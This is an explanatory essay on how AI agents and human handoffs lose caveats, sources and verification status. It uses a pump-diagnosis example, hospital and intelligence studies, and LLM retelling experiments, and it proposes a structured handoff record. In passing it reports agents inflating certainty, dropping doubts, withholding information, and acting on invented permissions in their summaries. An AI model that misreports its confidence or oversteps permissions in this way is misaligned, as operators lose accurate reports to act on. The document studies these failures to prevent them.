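# How Evidence and Confidence Should Travel With a Claim in Handoffs Between AI Agents and Human Operators

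## What passes between sender and receiver at a handoff

A handoff passes a claim, and responsibility for acting on it, from a sender to a receiver. Nurses hand over patients when a shift ends, control-room operators brief the crew that relieves them, and AI agents now pass diagnoses to other agents or to people. The receiver nearly always gets the conclusion. The design of the handoff determines whether the receiver also gets the evidence and the doubts, and learns that nobody checked the conclusion. Hospital handoffs are the best studied. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* collects estimates that handoff errors contribute to between 35% and nearly 80% of serious incidents in hospitals, a range wide enough to suggest that the estimates do not all measure the same thing.

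Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an AI agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. In a multi-agent pipeline, agents work in stages, each taking the previous agent's output as its input. The word "agent" is used loosely, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies it to any component that turns a prompt into a response. This broader definition suits the example below, where one agent only writes summaries.

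### A pump at night

A sensor agent reports high vibration on a cooling-water pump. A diagnosing agent examines the signal and assigns a 70% probability to bearing wear, 25% to a faulty sensor and 5% to other causes. Nobody has taken a reading by hand. A summarising agent, whose job is to keep the shift log short, writes "the pump has a bearing failure". The night operator reads that line and must decide whether to shut the pump down.

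The pump is invented, but a 25% chance of a bad sensor is plausible. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 20% of alarms from machine-monitoring systems are informative. The industry analysts interviewed for the paper wanted fewer false alarms, particularly those from faulty cables and sensors.

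Besides rounding 70% up to certainty, the summary left out the possibility of a faulty sensor, the only one that would make checking the pump with a handheld meter the obvious first move. It also changed "wear" to "failure", which implies a level of severity that nobody upstream had assessed. Löwenmark and colleagues note that monitoring systems detect and classify faults fairly well but mostly leave severity to human analysts because it is harder to assess. An operator who reads "failure" will not expect the bearing to run until the next planned stop, although a worn bearing may well do so.

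### Warrant and source types

What would entitle the operator to believe the line in the log? Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, take the word "warrant" from philosophy for this and define it as a pair:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

Here $O$ is the set of observations that ground the claim $P$, and $I$ is the set of admissible inference rules that lead from them to $P$. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, one whose correctness rests on something external, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A hand reading at the pump would add a new observation, but rewording the diagnosis or sending it through another tool would add neither.

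For the pump, $O$ contains only the sensor's high reading. "The pump is vibrating heavily" is an inference that assumes the sensor works, which is 75% likely by the diagnosing agent's own numbers.

Romanchuk and Bondar also sort tools by what their output can count as, and the same sorting works for single statements. This is the source type:

- An **observation** reports the state of something outside the system, such as a sensor value.
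- A **computation** transforms observations by a fixed procedure and adds no new statement about the world. The average vibration over the last hour is one.
- A **generated statement** comes from a language model or, to extend their scheme a little, from a person who gives an opinion.

The 70/25/5 split and the summary are both generated statements. In Romanchuk and Bondar's own example, a model returns "pneumonia" as a hypothesis with a score of 0.65, the surrounding software records it as an observation, and from then on the system may assert it without qualification.

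A statement keeps its source type whatever channel it comes through. If the morning shift's agent queries the log and finds "the pump has a bearing failure", it has observed the log entry but not the pump. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that gives attributed reports their own type. In that system, an authenticated message can establish that somebody reported something, but it can never be recorded as a direct observation of the thing reported.

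*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses a finer classification, adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, with separate classes for direct tool output, inference from that output, outside testimony, the absence of results, and claims with no basis. The class for absence matters in the pump example, because "nobody has taken a reading by hand" may mean only that the log shows no such reading.

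Under a strict reading of the definition of warrant, the agent's diagnosis has weak warrant however often the agent has been right before, because a language model is not a validated rule. That seems too harsh if mechanics have confirmed hundreds of the agent's past diagnoses. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from definitions and ran no experiments, and a designer can use the three source types without accepting their conclusion about models.

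### Provenance, confidence and verification status

Warrant does not fit in a log line. Information about it does, and designers easily run the different pieces of that information together.

Provenance is the record of a claim's sources, the steps that produced it and who passed it on. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model for such records from the web standards body W3C, covers the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. For the pump, the record would include the sensor and the time of its reading, the diagnosing agent and any tools it ran, and the summarising agent. Provenance differs from warrant because the record can be complete even when the sensor it leads back to is broken.

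Confidence is how probable the sender thinks the claim is, here 70%. Intelligence analysts use the word differently. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind analysts across the US intelligence agencies, separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and forbid stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In those terms, bearing wear is "likely", but confidence in the basis should be low because the claim depends on one sensor. Below, "confidence" always means the probability. Provenance and verification status cover much of what ODNI means by the word.

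Verification status records whether anyone has checked the claim and, if so, who did and how. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) gives it its own field in a protocol for delegating tasks between agents, because provenance showed who produced a result but not how anyone had verified it. The field has five values: unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified and human-verified. The pump diagnosis would be marked unverified.

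*Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents diagnose faults in bearings and motors from sensor data. An ordinary rule-following program, the host, tests each measuring tool on labelled reference signals before the tool's result may count as support. A result without that backing stays advisory, however confident the model is. The system names a fault class for every sample, including doubtful ones, and records whether the class passed the host's final check. If a summary gave the class without that record, readers could not tell the doubtful diagnoses from the sound ones.

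Any one of these can reach the operator without the others:

| What the operator reads | Provenance | Confidence | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bearing wear, 70%" | missing | present | missing |
| "Bearing wear, according to the diagnosing agent, from the pump's vibration sensor" | present | missing | missing |
| "Bearing wear; nobody has taken a reading by hand" | missing | missing | present |
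| "The pump has a bearing failure" | missing | missing | missing |

If the operator receives only the 70% chance of bearing wear, they can weigh it against the cost of a shutdown but can't tell that it rests on one sensor. If they receive only the provenance, they know which sensor to test but have no particular reason to test it. A note that the hand reading is missing gives them a reason to send someone out, but not a way to tell whether the chance of bearing wear is 70% or 10%.

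Researchers who measure these losses have to check the parts separately. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats an agent's output as having complete provenance only if it passes five checks. The output must be well formed and contain a claim, repeat the support status the agent received, name the same source, keep the supplied evidence, and correctly list the stages the claim has gone through. An agent that copies the source but changes "unsupported" to "supported" fails. But the score covers one stage at a time, so a perfect score at the last stage does not show that the earlier stages kept everything.

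Even a flawless record doesn't establish whether the claim is true. He and Yu specify that their system does not infer that an authenticated or supported claim is true, or that an unsupported claim is false. The unsupported summary saying the pump has a failed bearing may still be correct, in which case the operator who believed it was lucky.

### Calibration

A stated 70% is useful only if claims stated at 70% come true about 70% of the time. That match is calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the standard definition, which for a stated confidence $c$ amounts to

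$$\Pr(\text{claim is correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c.$$

Suppose the diagnosing agent has reported "bearing wear, 70%" on 100 earlier occasions, and mechanics opened the machine each time. If they found wear in 70 cases, the agent is calibrated at that level. If they found it in 45, the agent is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and the operator would do better to read its "70%" as "45%". A single case, such as tonight's bearing turning out to be sound, is almost no evidence about the agent's calibration, because a calibrated 70% allows for 30 misses in every 100 cases.

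Suppose the summarising agent then rewrites all 100 diagnoses as "the pump has a bearing failure". Even if wear was present in 70 cases, the operator now reads 100 unqualified assertions, at least 30 of which are false. The pipeline can therefore be badly overconfident even when the diagnosing agent is perfectly calibrated, and improving that agent's calibration won't fix the problem.

Calibrated confidence numbers can also fail to help an operator prioritize. Suppose 120 of 200 alarms come from real bearing wear. One agent assigns 60% confidence to every alarm. Another assigns 90% to 100 alarms, of which 90 are real, and 30% to the other 100, of which 30 are real. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but the operator can use only the second agent's numbers to decide which pumps to look at first. Wang and colleagues call this ability to separate real alarms from false ones discrimination,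 and they measure it separately from calibration.

Language models tend to fall short on both counts because their stated confidence clusters at a few high values. When Wang and colleagues sampled three small open models on a set of training questions, fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 0.5, and confidence in the wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale. The figure may differ for a larger model reading vibration data, but anyone who relies on a diagnosing agent's stated confidence of 70% should first check how often that agent reports a value as low as 30%.

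### How a handoff differs from a message

The missing 25% would matter much less if the summarising agent had posted its line on a dashboard that nobody had to act on. But the operator now has to decide what to do about the pump, even if the decision is to do nothing. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the difference: "Communication shares information; handoff transfers operational responsibility." Hospitals make the same distinction. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* quotes a definition that describes a transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for a patient's care, and the information is there to support that transfer.

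The diagnosing agent can hand over the job of acting, but nobody can discipline it afterwards, so people have to remain accountable throughout. Reid and colleagues ask for an identifiable party who answers for each agent's actions. In the pump example, that would be whoever runs the pipeline, and they remain accountable for a bad summary even after the operator has made a decision.

The transfer of responsibility makes a clean-looking output dangerous. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent has to commit to one answer before the next component can use it, and that very different levels of uncertainty lead to the same answer. A split of 70/25/5 produces "bearing failure", as would 98/1/1 or 36/34/30, which is close to a three-way tie. The operator should act differently in each case but reads the same words. People also tend to accept AI output without enough scrutiny, which the *International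 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias, and a tidy sentence in an official log does nothing to discourage it.

In the narrowly scoped commercial systems that Reid and colleagues learned about from industry, a routing agent typically passes the whole original context to the specialist agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. This works when the receiver is a program with space for the full record. It works less well when the receiver is a person who has to read forty log lines at three in the morning, which is why the pipeline in this example includes a summarising agent.

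Clinicians treat a good handoff as two-way. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* describes it as communication in which both parties construct an agreed understanding of the patient. The summarising agent's message may be one-way, because the night operator can't ask the agent what the 70% referred to unless someone has built a way to do so.

A handoff also transfers responsibility, and the moment of transfer can be unclear. In *Patient handover between ambulance crew and healthcare professionals in Icelandic emergency departments*, staff often could not say when or to whom responsibility for the patient passed, and their views did not depend on their profession. Responsibility for the pump can be unclear in the same way. If the summary enters the log at 02:10 and the operator opens the log at 02:50, nobody is looking after the pump for those forty minutes, because the pipeline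 has finished its work and the operator does not know there is a decision to make.

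## How caveats and sources get lost along a chain

The claim about the pump lost its caveats in a single handoff, and more handoffs will follow. The night operator will brief the morning shift, someone on that shift will write a work order, and a maintenance planner will read it without opening the log. In a chain like this, each receiver becomes the next sender and can pass on only what they received. Unless someone goes back to the diagnosing agent's original output, the planner won't learn about the 25% chance of a faulty sensor.

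### Spoken, noted and printed handoffs

In a 2007 hospital study, Bhabra and colleagues had doctors pass 20 facts about each of 12 invented patients through five successive handoffs. They randomly assigned the doctors to use speech alone, speech with the receiver taking notes, or a typed sheet. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Psst! Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* (2011), 2.5% of the facts survived with speech alone, 85% with notes and 99% with the sheet.

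Pothier and colleagues had run a smaller pilot on nursing handoffs in 2005, comparing the same three methods. Wong, Yee and Turner (2008), in *Clinical Handover Literature Review*, summarise its results, which look worse for note-taking:

| Method | Nursing pilot, 2005 | Doctors, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | nothing left after three handoffs | 2.5% left after five |
| Speech with notes | 31% left after five | 85% left after five |
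| Typed sheet | minimal loss | 99% left after five |

Pothier and Monteiro worked on both experiments, so the experiments' agreement about speech and typed sheets isn't fully independent evidence. The gap between 31% and 85% suggests that "taking notes" covers very different practices.

It also shows how quickly a tolerable loss compounds. If every handoff keeps the same share $r$ of the facts, then $r^5$ of them remain after five. The nurses' 31% corresponds to $r \approx 0.79$, and the doctors' 85% to $r \approx 0.97$. The 2.5% for speech alone corresponds to losing about half the facts at each handoff. Someone who audited a single nursing handoff and found four in five facts intact might well call it acceptable.

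A typed sheet preserves mistakes as well as facts. Wong and colleagues point out that the 99% depends on somebody updating the sheet correctly. They describe a 2007 study in which Arora and colleagues compared doctors' written handoff notes with the charts of 165 patients. The notes disagreed with 27% of the medication entries in the charts, and 63% of the errors were still there after the first day. A printed log for the pump would likewise pass "bearing failure" to every later shift, even if that diagnosis was wrong.

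Real handoffs also lose more information through omission than through error. In a 2011 study summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, Maughan and colleagues observed more than 100 emergency-department handoffs covering almost 1,000 patients. Doctors left out physical examination findings in 45% of the handoffs and got them wrong in 13%. For laboratory results, the figures were 29% and 3.7%. A receiver may notice a wrong value because it conflicts with what they see in the patient, but a missing caveat creates no conflict to alert them.

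### Layering in the Iraq weapons estimate

Caveats can get lost even when writers don't have to rely on memory. In October 2002, professionals at the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes with the earlier documents to hand. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the estimate in 2004 and found that analysts had built on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainties, which it called "layering". Analysts often have to build on earlier judgments, and the committee did not object to that.

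The estimate put Iraq's stock of chemical agents at probably 100 metric tons or more, possibly 500, and judged that Iraq had added much of it in the last year. The claim that the stock was new rested on a series of inferences:

1. Satellite images showed trucks moving material at munitions depots. Some were tankers of a type that analysts associated with chemical weapons.
2. From the tankers, analysts inferred that the cargo included chemical munitions.
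3. From the movement of chemical munitions, they inferred that Iraq had resumed production.
4. From resumed production, they inferred that much of the stock was recent.

The tanker is the weak point, because a similar truck might carry water for firefighting. Someone who read only the fourth step would have no reason to ask about trucks. The committee concluded that the tonnage was an analytical judgment and that no intelligence reporting pointed to a stockpile of that size. A presidential commission that reviewed the same intelligence in 2005 concluded that analysts had relied too heavily on the tankers. Inspectors found no such stockpile after the invasion.

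This kind of reasoning can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts had given each of the three inferences a 70% chance of being right, provided the one before it was right. The probability that all three hold would be $0.7^3$, or about 34%. Each analyst could honestly call their own step "likely" even though the conclusion, on this evidence alone, was more likely wrong than right. The real estimate also drew on other evidence, so 34% is not meant as the figure analysts should have given.

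The maintenance planner can repeat the pattern. If the work order lists "bearing failure", the planner may infer that the pump is lubricated too rarely and shorten the lubrication interval for six similar pumps, even though nobody has opened the bearing to confirm the failure.

### A hundred retellings by a language model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) played a game of telephone with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. They then passed its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

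Their first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 marked pieces of information. On average, 8.8 of these (34%) survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The final text was about 50 words long. When the researchers asked the model to write it up for a human reader, the model recovered almost none of the lost information, unsurprisingly, since the last agent had never seen the original.

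Few real pipelines have 100 stages, so the order in which details are lost matters more than the total lost. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges, such as "likely to increase" for the budget, and the opinions and arguments that the article attributed to named people had a half-life of one retelling. Percentages and direct quotations had half-lives of one to three retellings. A pipeline with two or three agents is therefore long enough to lose hedges and evidence while keeping names.

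In their second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same factual content but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and scored how assertive each sounded from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. The most hedged texts gained 1.7 points on average, while the most assertive lost 2.3. This drop complicates their inference that tentative claims turn into flat assertions, which they call certainty inflation.

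So the chain did not make everything sound certain. It made everything sound about equally certain, which for a receiver may be just as bad. The five most hedged versions started 3.06 points below the five most assertive ones and finished 0.25 points below them. On average, then, a difference of one point in the sender's stated certainty arrived as

$$\frac{0.25}{3.06} \approx 0.08$$

of a point. An operator at the end of such a chain could hardly tell a 30% diagnosis from a 95% one by its tone. The wording would have lost nearly all its discrimination, even if it happened to match the average accuracy of the diagnoses.

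The researchers then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either originals or versions that had gone through 100 retellings. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the project. That group did notice that something was missing, and rated the information as less sufficient.

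Readers of the sweetener texts, by contrast, found the retold versions more credible. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. The two results come from different texts, so together they don't show that people trust a text more because it tells them less. The sweetener originals were also deliberately odd, and readers have good reason to trust a sober paraphrase more than a text that uses the phrase "mathematical fact". The result for the hedged text is worrying because readers also thought the retold version expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, and they could not tell from the wording that the confidence came from the retelling.

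Two further experiments in the same paper are relevant to the pump. In one, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on texts with four arguments about a policy, two strong and two weak, judged by what people find persuasive. After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25% of their key content and the weak ones 14%. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% when it was passed on alone but only 14% when it shared the text with three others. There were only eight arguments, and the difference between strong and weak ones in how much they lost by sharing a text was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the 25% chance of a faulty sensor is more likely to be lost because it always appears next to a 70% chance of bearing wear.

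The other experiment tracked emotional tone, which changed mostly at the last step. Posts expressing worry about a new job still read as anxious in 96% of chains after 100 retellings between agents. When the researchers told the model to share the text with a human reader, the figure dropped to 27%, and 55% of the posts read mainly as hopeful. The model may treat a vibration alarm differently from a post about a new job. Still, anyone who tests a pipeline should test the agent that writes for people separately, since it can add a distortion that none of the earlier agents showed.

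### How far the loss depends on the instruction and the model

An agent that is told to "share the important parts" and drops a hedge has arguably followed the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara used that instruction throughout, so their results don't show whether adding a sentence such as "keep every expression of doubt" would have preserved the hedges.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) varied the instruction, running 50-step chains in which each agent had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Open-ended instructions made different starting texts converge more than constrained ones did. Texts late in a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so a test of a single handoff can miss changes that appear later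 in the chain. However, none of the four measures captures facts or caveats, so the results support strict instructions only indirectly.

Translation leaves an agent less freedom, since a translator isn't supposed to choose which parts matter. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times, and measured the share of statements in the result that the original document supported. That share still fell, even though the measure ignores omitted facts. How fast it fell depended heavily on the language. With news articles and the Llama model, it fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. When Llama and a weaker model, Mistral, took random turns on the Thai route, they did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. A lower temperature, which makes a model's word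 choice less random, and a more restrictive prompt both reduced the distortion.

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that some distortion is unavoidable, but the models they used don't support so strong a claim. Their Llama, Mistral and Gemma models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Perez and colleagues used models from the same period, the largest open one with 70 billion parameters. Gemini 3.0 Flash is newer but belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. None of the three teams tested the strongest models of 2026.

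Stronger models would probably do much better at translation, where facts are lost only through mistakes. It is less clear that they would do better when told to "share the important parts", because a more capable model may just be better at producing the crisp line the instruction calls for. The summarising agent in the pump example failed because it had to keep the log short, not because it lacked ability. For short pipelines of current models, the retelling experiments are better evidence about what is lost first than about how much is lost.

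Their uniform chains also leave out a good deal of what happens in working systems, where agents have different jobs and different information. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined execution records from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted what went wrong into 14 types of failure. Several of them occur at handoffs:

- An agent withholds information that another agent needs. In one case a supervising agent kept trying to log in with an email address, while the agent that knew the service wanted a phone number did not mention it.
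- An agent ignores what another agent has told it.
- An agent receives an unclear or incomplete message and carries on without asking.
- The system loses part of the conversation history, or the conversation restarts and the agents lose the context they had built up.
- Nobody verifies the result, or somebody verifies it badly.

This widens the search to receivers, whereas the retelling experiments attributed all the loss to senders. A diagnosing agent can accurately pass on all three probabilities to a scheduling agent that reads only the top one, and the message log would show nothing wrong. The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied mostly did programming and mathematics with models of the GPT-4o generation, so the list is useful for deciding where to look, but the frequencies may not carry over to a plant.

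### Four ways to lose a caveat

These losses come about in different ways, and a check that catches one can miss another.

Compression is the simplest way caveats get lost, because the output has less room than the input. In the library experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the model mostly deleted information rather than replacing it. Deletions are hard to catch with the usual accuracy check, which looks in the source for support for each sentence of a summary. "Probable bearing wear on the cooling-water pump" would pass, because the diagnosing agent did think bearing wear was probable. The check also has to look in the summary for each doubt raised in the source, which would show that the faulty sensor and the missing hand reading had been left out.

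Rewording changes a claim without shortening it. "Wear" becomes "failure", or "70%" becomes "likely", then "appears to have", then "has". A busy editor might let each of these paraphrases through, so comparing each message with the one before it makes the chain look more accurate than it is. The last message needs to be compared with the first. Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry shed its load and wrote off a car. After two rounds, the car was only damaged. After a hundred, a small car in the story had received compensation for an accident that included an explosion.

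In the same story, the number 50,000 remained through all hundred rounds, but its meaning changed. It started as the value of the car in pounds, was a fine in dollars by round ten, and later became the compensation. Caveats can likewise get separated from their claims while remaining in the text or elsewhere in the system. Suppose the shift log has a notice at the top that all automated diagnoses are unverified. Somebody who copies only the line about the pump into a work order leaves that notice behind. An auditor would still find the doubt on record in the log, as would an auditor of the Iraq estimate who found the original analysis of the trucks. In July 2026 Hu reported that ordinary summaries and stored notes often drop the mark "unverified", and that later decisions change as a result.

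Claims can also lose their sources as agents pass them along. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave their agents a text that presented three perspectives on data privacy as views that people hold. Over the chain, frameworks and numbered lists replaced phrases like "one perspective emphasizes", and on average fewer than one of the three perspectives survived. In the pump example, "the diagnosing agent suspects bearing wear" would turn into a list of fault factors with bearing wear at the top. The planner could not tell from the list that bearing wear was only a suspicion, or whose suspicion it was.

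Finally, the format may have no room for doubt. If the maintenance system accepts only one fault code per machine, even a careful agent told to preserve uncertainty has to enter "bearing" and leave out the rest. Such forms work best for clear cases, and limited evidence from hospitals suggests that unclear cases get worse handoffs in general. In a 2005 study described by Wong and colleagues, Bruce and Suserud interviewed six Swedish emergency nurses and found that ambulance crews gave better handoffs for patients with a well-defined illness than for those with complex problems or an indistinct diagnosis. Six interviews can't establish how common this is or whether forms played any part.

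A designer can test for this fault before the system handles any real alarms. The test is to enter the pump's actual state at the first stage, including its three probabilities and the missing hand reading, and see which fields the last stage has for them. If only a free-text comment can hold them, the designer should also check whether the next program reads comments.

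## What to write down with each claim

If the maintenance system is going to record doubt, someone has to choose the fields for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the typical agent log as text with no source, time or indication of how much to trust it.

A claim that someone may act on needs a handoff record with nine fields, based on several proposals for agent reports and memories. No study cited here tested all nine together, so the main reason to include each one is the error that omitting it causes.

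### The nine fields

The record starts with the claim, in one sentence that somebody could check. "The pump has a bearing failure" is too vague, because "failure" could mean a seized bearing or a slightly rough one. A mechanic who opened the pump might not be able to tell whether the claim was right, and then nobody could measure the agent's calibration. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents submit one-sentence factual claims, each with the identifiers of the documents behind it and of any earlier shared belief it relies on.

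Source type records whether the claim is an observation, a computation or a generated statement. Without it, a receiver can mistake an agent's own reasoning for something established. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for a version of this error by comparing the summaries that agents write for their successors with a ledger of the agents' actual permissions. Summaries from two open-weight models contained an unsupported restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases, and an unsupported permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. In the development runs, most of the unsupported restrictions came after the agent had reasoned that an action needed approval. When Chu replaced the unsupported permissions with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

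The evidence field holds the observations behind the claim, or a link to them. Without them, the receiver can't notice that the claim depends on a single sensor. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) limits the sender to two supporting sentences, copied word for word from numbered documents, so the evidence doesn't change when the claim is reworded. The sender also has to leave out things that influenced the claim but don't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), draws this distinction. If a report of a bearing failure on another pump nudged the diagnosing agent towards 70%, that report belongs in the provenance, because listing it as evidence would make the claim look better supported than it is.

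Recording a claim's verification status keeps two shifts from each assuming that the other took the hand reading. If the sender's confidence is also recorded, as a number or in words, a claim the sender was 70% sure of is less likely to be passed on as certain.

Alternatives the agent has not ruled out need their own field. An operator who receives a diagnosis with only "70% confident" attached knows that it may be wrong, but not what else to check. A mechanic, for example, might strip the pump when the fault is a loose cable. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* requires the sender to point out what could be wrong with its answer, and to say so explicitly if it finds no uncertainty. That rule is worth copying, because an empty field could mean either that there are no alternatives or that the agent omitted them.

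Next comes the observation that would change the conclusion. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026), every handoff ends with one concrete next action and the reason why it could change, verify or falsify the answer. For the pump, the action is a reading with a handheld meter. A normal reading would point to the sensor. A high one would rule the sensor out and leave bearing wear at

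$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.05} \approx 93\%,$$

provided that the other causes would also make the pump vibrate. Without this field, the operator may choose a check that can't separate the explanations, such as looking at the same sensor again.

The record also needs the time of the observation, which may be much earlier than the log entry, and an expiry time after which the receiver should check again. For example, in invented conversations from *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), someone mentioned early on that a user called Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost the role in a session that the memory never received. Two memory products stored the old remark as a plain fact with no sign of its age, and an agent that relied on it wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other.

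Finally, the record names who can answer questions. This should be someone with access to the original data, since the last agent in a chain may have seen only a summary. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a person a question with set answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. A default would also be useful at night when the operator is the one asking. If the analyst didn't answer within fifteen minutes, the operator would take the hand reading.

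### The pump record

With some invented readings and times, the diagnosing agent's record might look like this:

| Field | Handoff record | What "the pump has a bearing failure" conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A bearing in the cooling-water pump is worn | A bearing has failed |
| Source type | Generated by the diagnosing agent from one observation | Reads like an observation |
| Evidence | Vibration sensor: 7.9 mm/s, against a usual 2.5; link to the signal | None |
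| Verification status | Unverified; the log contains no hand reading | Reads as if someone had checked |
| Confidence | 70% | Reads as certain |
| Live alternatives | Faulty sensor, 25%; other causes, 5% | None |
| What would change it | A handheld reading: normal points to the sensor, high raises bearing wear to about 93% | Nothing |
| Time and expiry | Observed 01:55; take a new reading before acting on this after 04:00 | Only the time of the log entry, 02:10 |
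| Questions to | On-call vibration analyst, who can open the diagnosing agent's full output | Nobody |

The record is about 80 words long, compared with six for the summary. The record makes the easy next step obvious, though it doesn't give the operator enough information to decide whether to stop the pump. An operator who opens it at 02:50 can also see that the reading is almost an hour old.

### Passing a record through five agents

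In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou tested a smaller record that contained the claim's support status, source, evidence and handoff history. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that were labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them.

Each claim went through five agents. Every agent started without memory of earlier stages and had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one. In the plain-text version, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received the claim together with the record and had to return both in a structured format. No agent received new evidence. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times in each setting. Five chains each used a different model at all five stages, and another used the five models in a fixed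 order.

A small language model then judged whether the final text and the original claim implied each other. If they did, the meaning had not changed. If the final text implied the original claim but not the reverse, the agents had added something.

| After five agents | One model, plain text | One model, record | Five models, plain text | Five models, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
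| Original claim plus additions | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Part or all of the claim lost | 11.3% | 1.0% | 19.1% | 1.5% |

The 31.3% figure somewhat overstates the loss, because another 28.9% of the final texts still contained the original claim. But adding detail to an unsupported claim does not improve it. In the mixed plain-text chain, 59% of the factual statements in the average final text had no support in either the original claim or the evidence, compared with 3% with the record.

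The experiment can't establish that mixing models does harm, though the table also seems to show this. In the mixed plain-text chain, 79.3% of claims still had their meaning after the third model, but only 41.6% did after the fourth, Mistral 7B. Mistral always came fourth, so a different order or a different fourth model might have given a very different result.

The prompt makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the record. An agent that receives a bare sentence and a request for a "verified" summary may well correct the sentence or support it from memory, and both count as changes. Agents with the record also knew that the claim lacked support. Cao and Dou did not test a third version, plain text with the word "unsupported" in front, which would have separated the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the structure. They also did not remove fields one at a time,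 so the source, the evidence or the history may have contributed nothing.

The agents with the record also seem to have copied the claim instead of summarising it. Cao and Dou measured the distance in meaning between each text and the original claim, with 0 for identical texts. In the mixed chain with the record, the average distance was 0.000 after each of the first three agents, which is hard to achieve without repeating the claim almost word for word. Copying a claim is right, but these claims were already single sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that a record would help an agent that has to cut forty log lines down to one.

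Another limit is that every claim had the same status. An agent that wrote "unsupported" on everything would have passed every status check, so the results don't show whether agents can track which claims have support.

The models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and there is some evidence that this matters. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had people play a game loosely based on nursing work and write notes for the next player. They then combined the notes with the game's log into reports on 13 unfinished games. One method marked each fact as corroborated, single-source or conflicting before writing the report. With GPT-4.1-mini, its median misinformation score was about a quarter of the score for summarising the same material directly. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, direct summarising did as well as the structured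 method. Cao and Dou's improvement might also shrink with a stronger model, at least for claims this short.

At the Mistral stage of the mixed chain, 95.8% of outputs kept the claim's meaning, but only 64.6% kept the complete record. A formatting error alone counted as a failure, so the outputs that failed didn't necessarily lose the claim's "unsupported" label. Still, ordinary software can copy a status or a source without error, so a designer has little reason to send those fields through a language model. The model can add new claims without rewriting the ones it received.

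### One record per claim or per message

Writing a single record for a whole message takes less work, but it gives the same label to statements that need different ones. If the pump message has the status "unverified", the label covers both the diagnosis and the sensor value, so the operator may doubt that the sensor gave a high reading at all. A confidence of 70% is worse because the operator can't tell which sentence it applies to.

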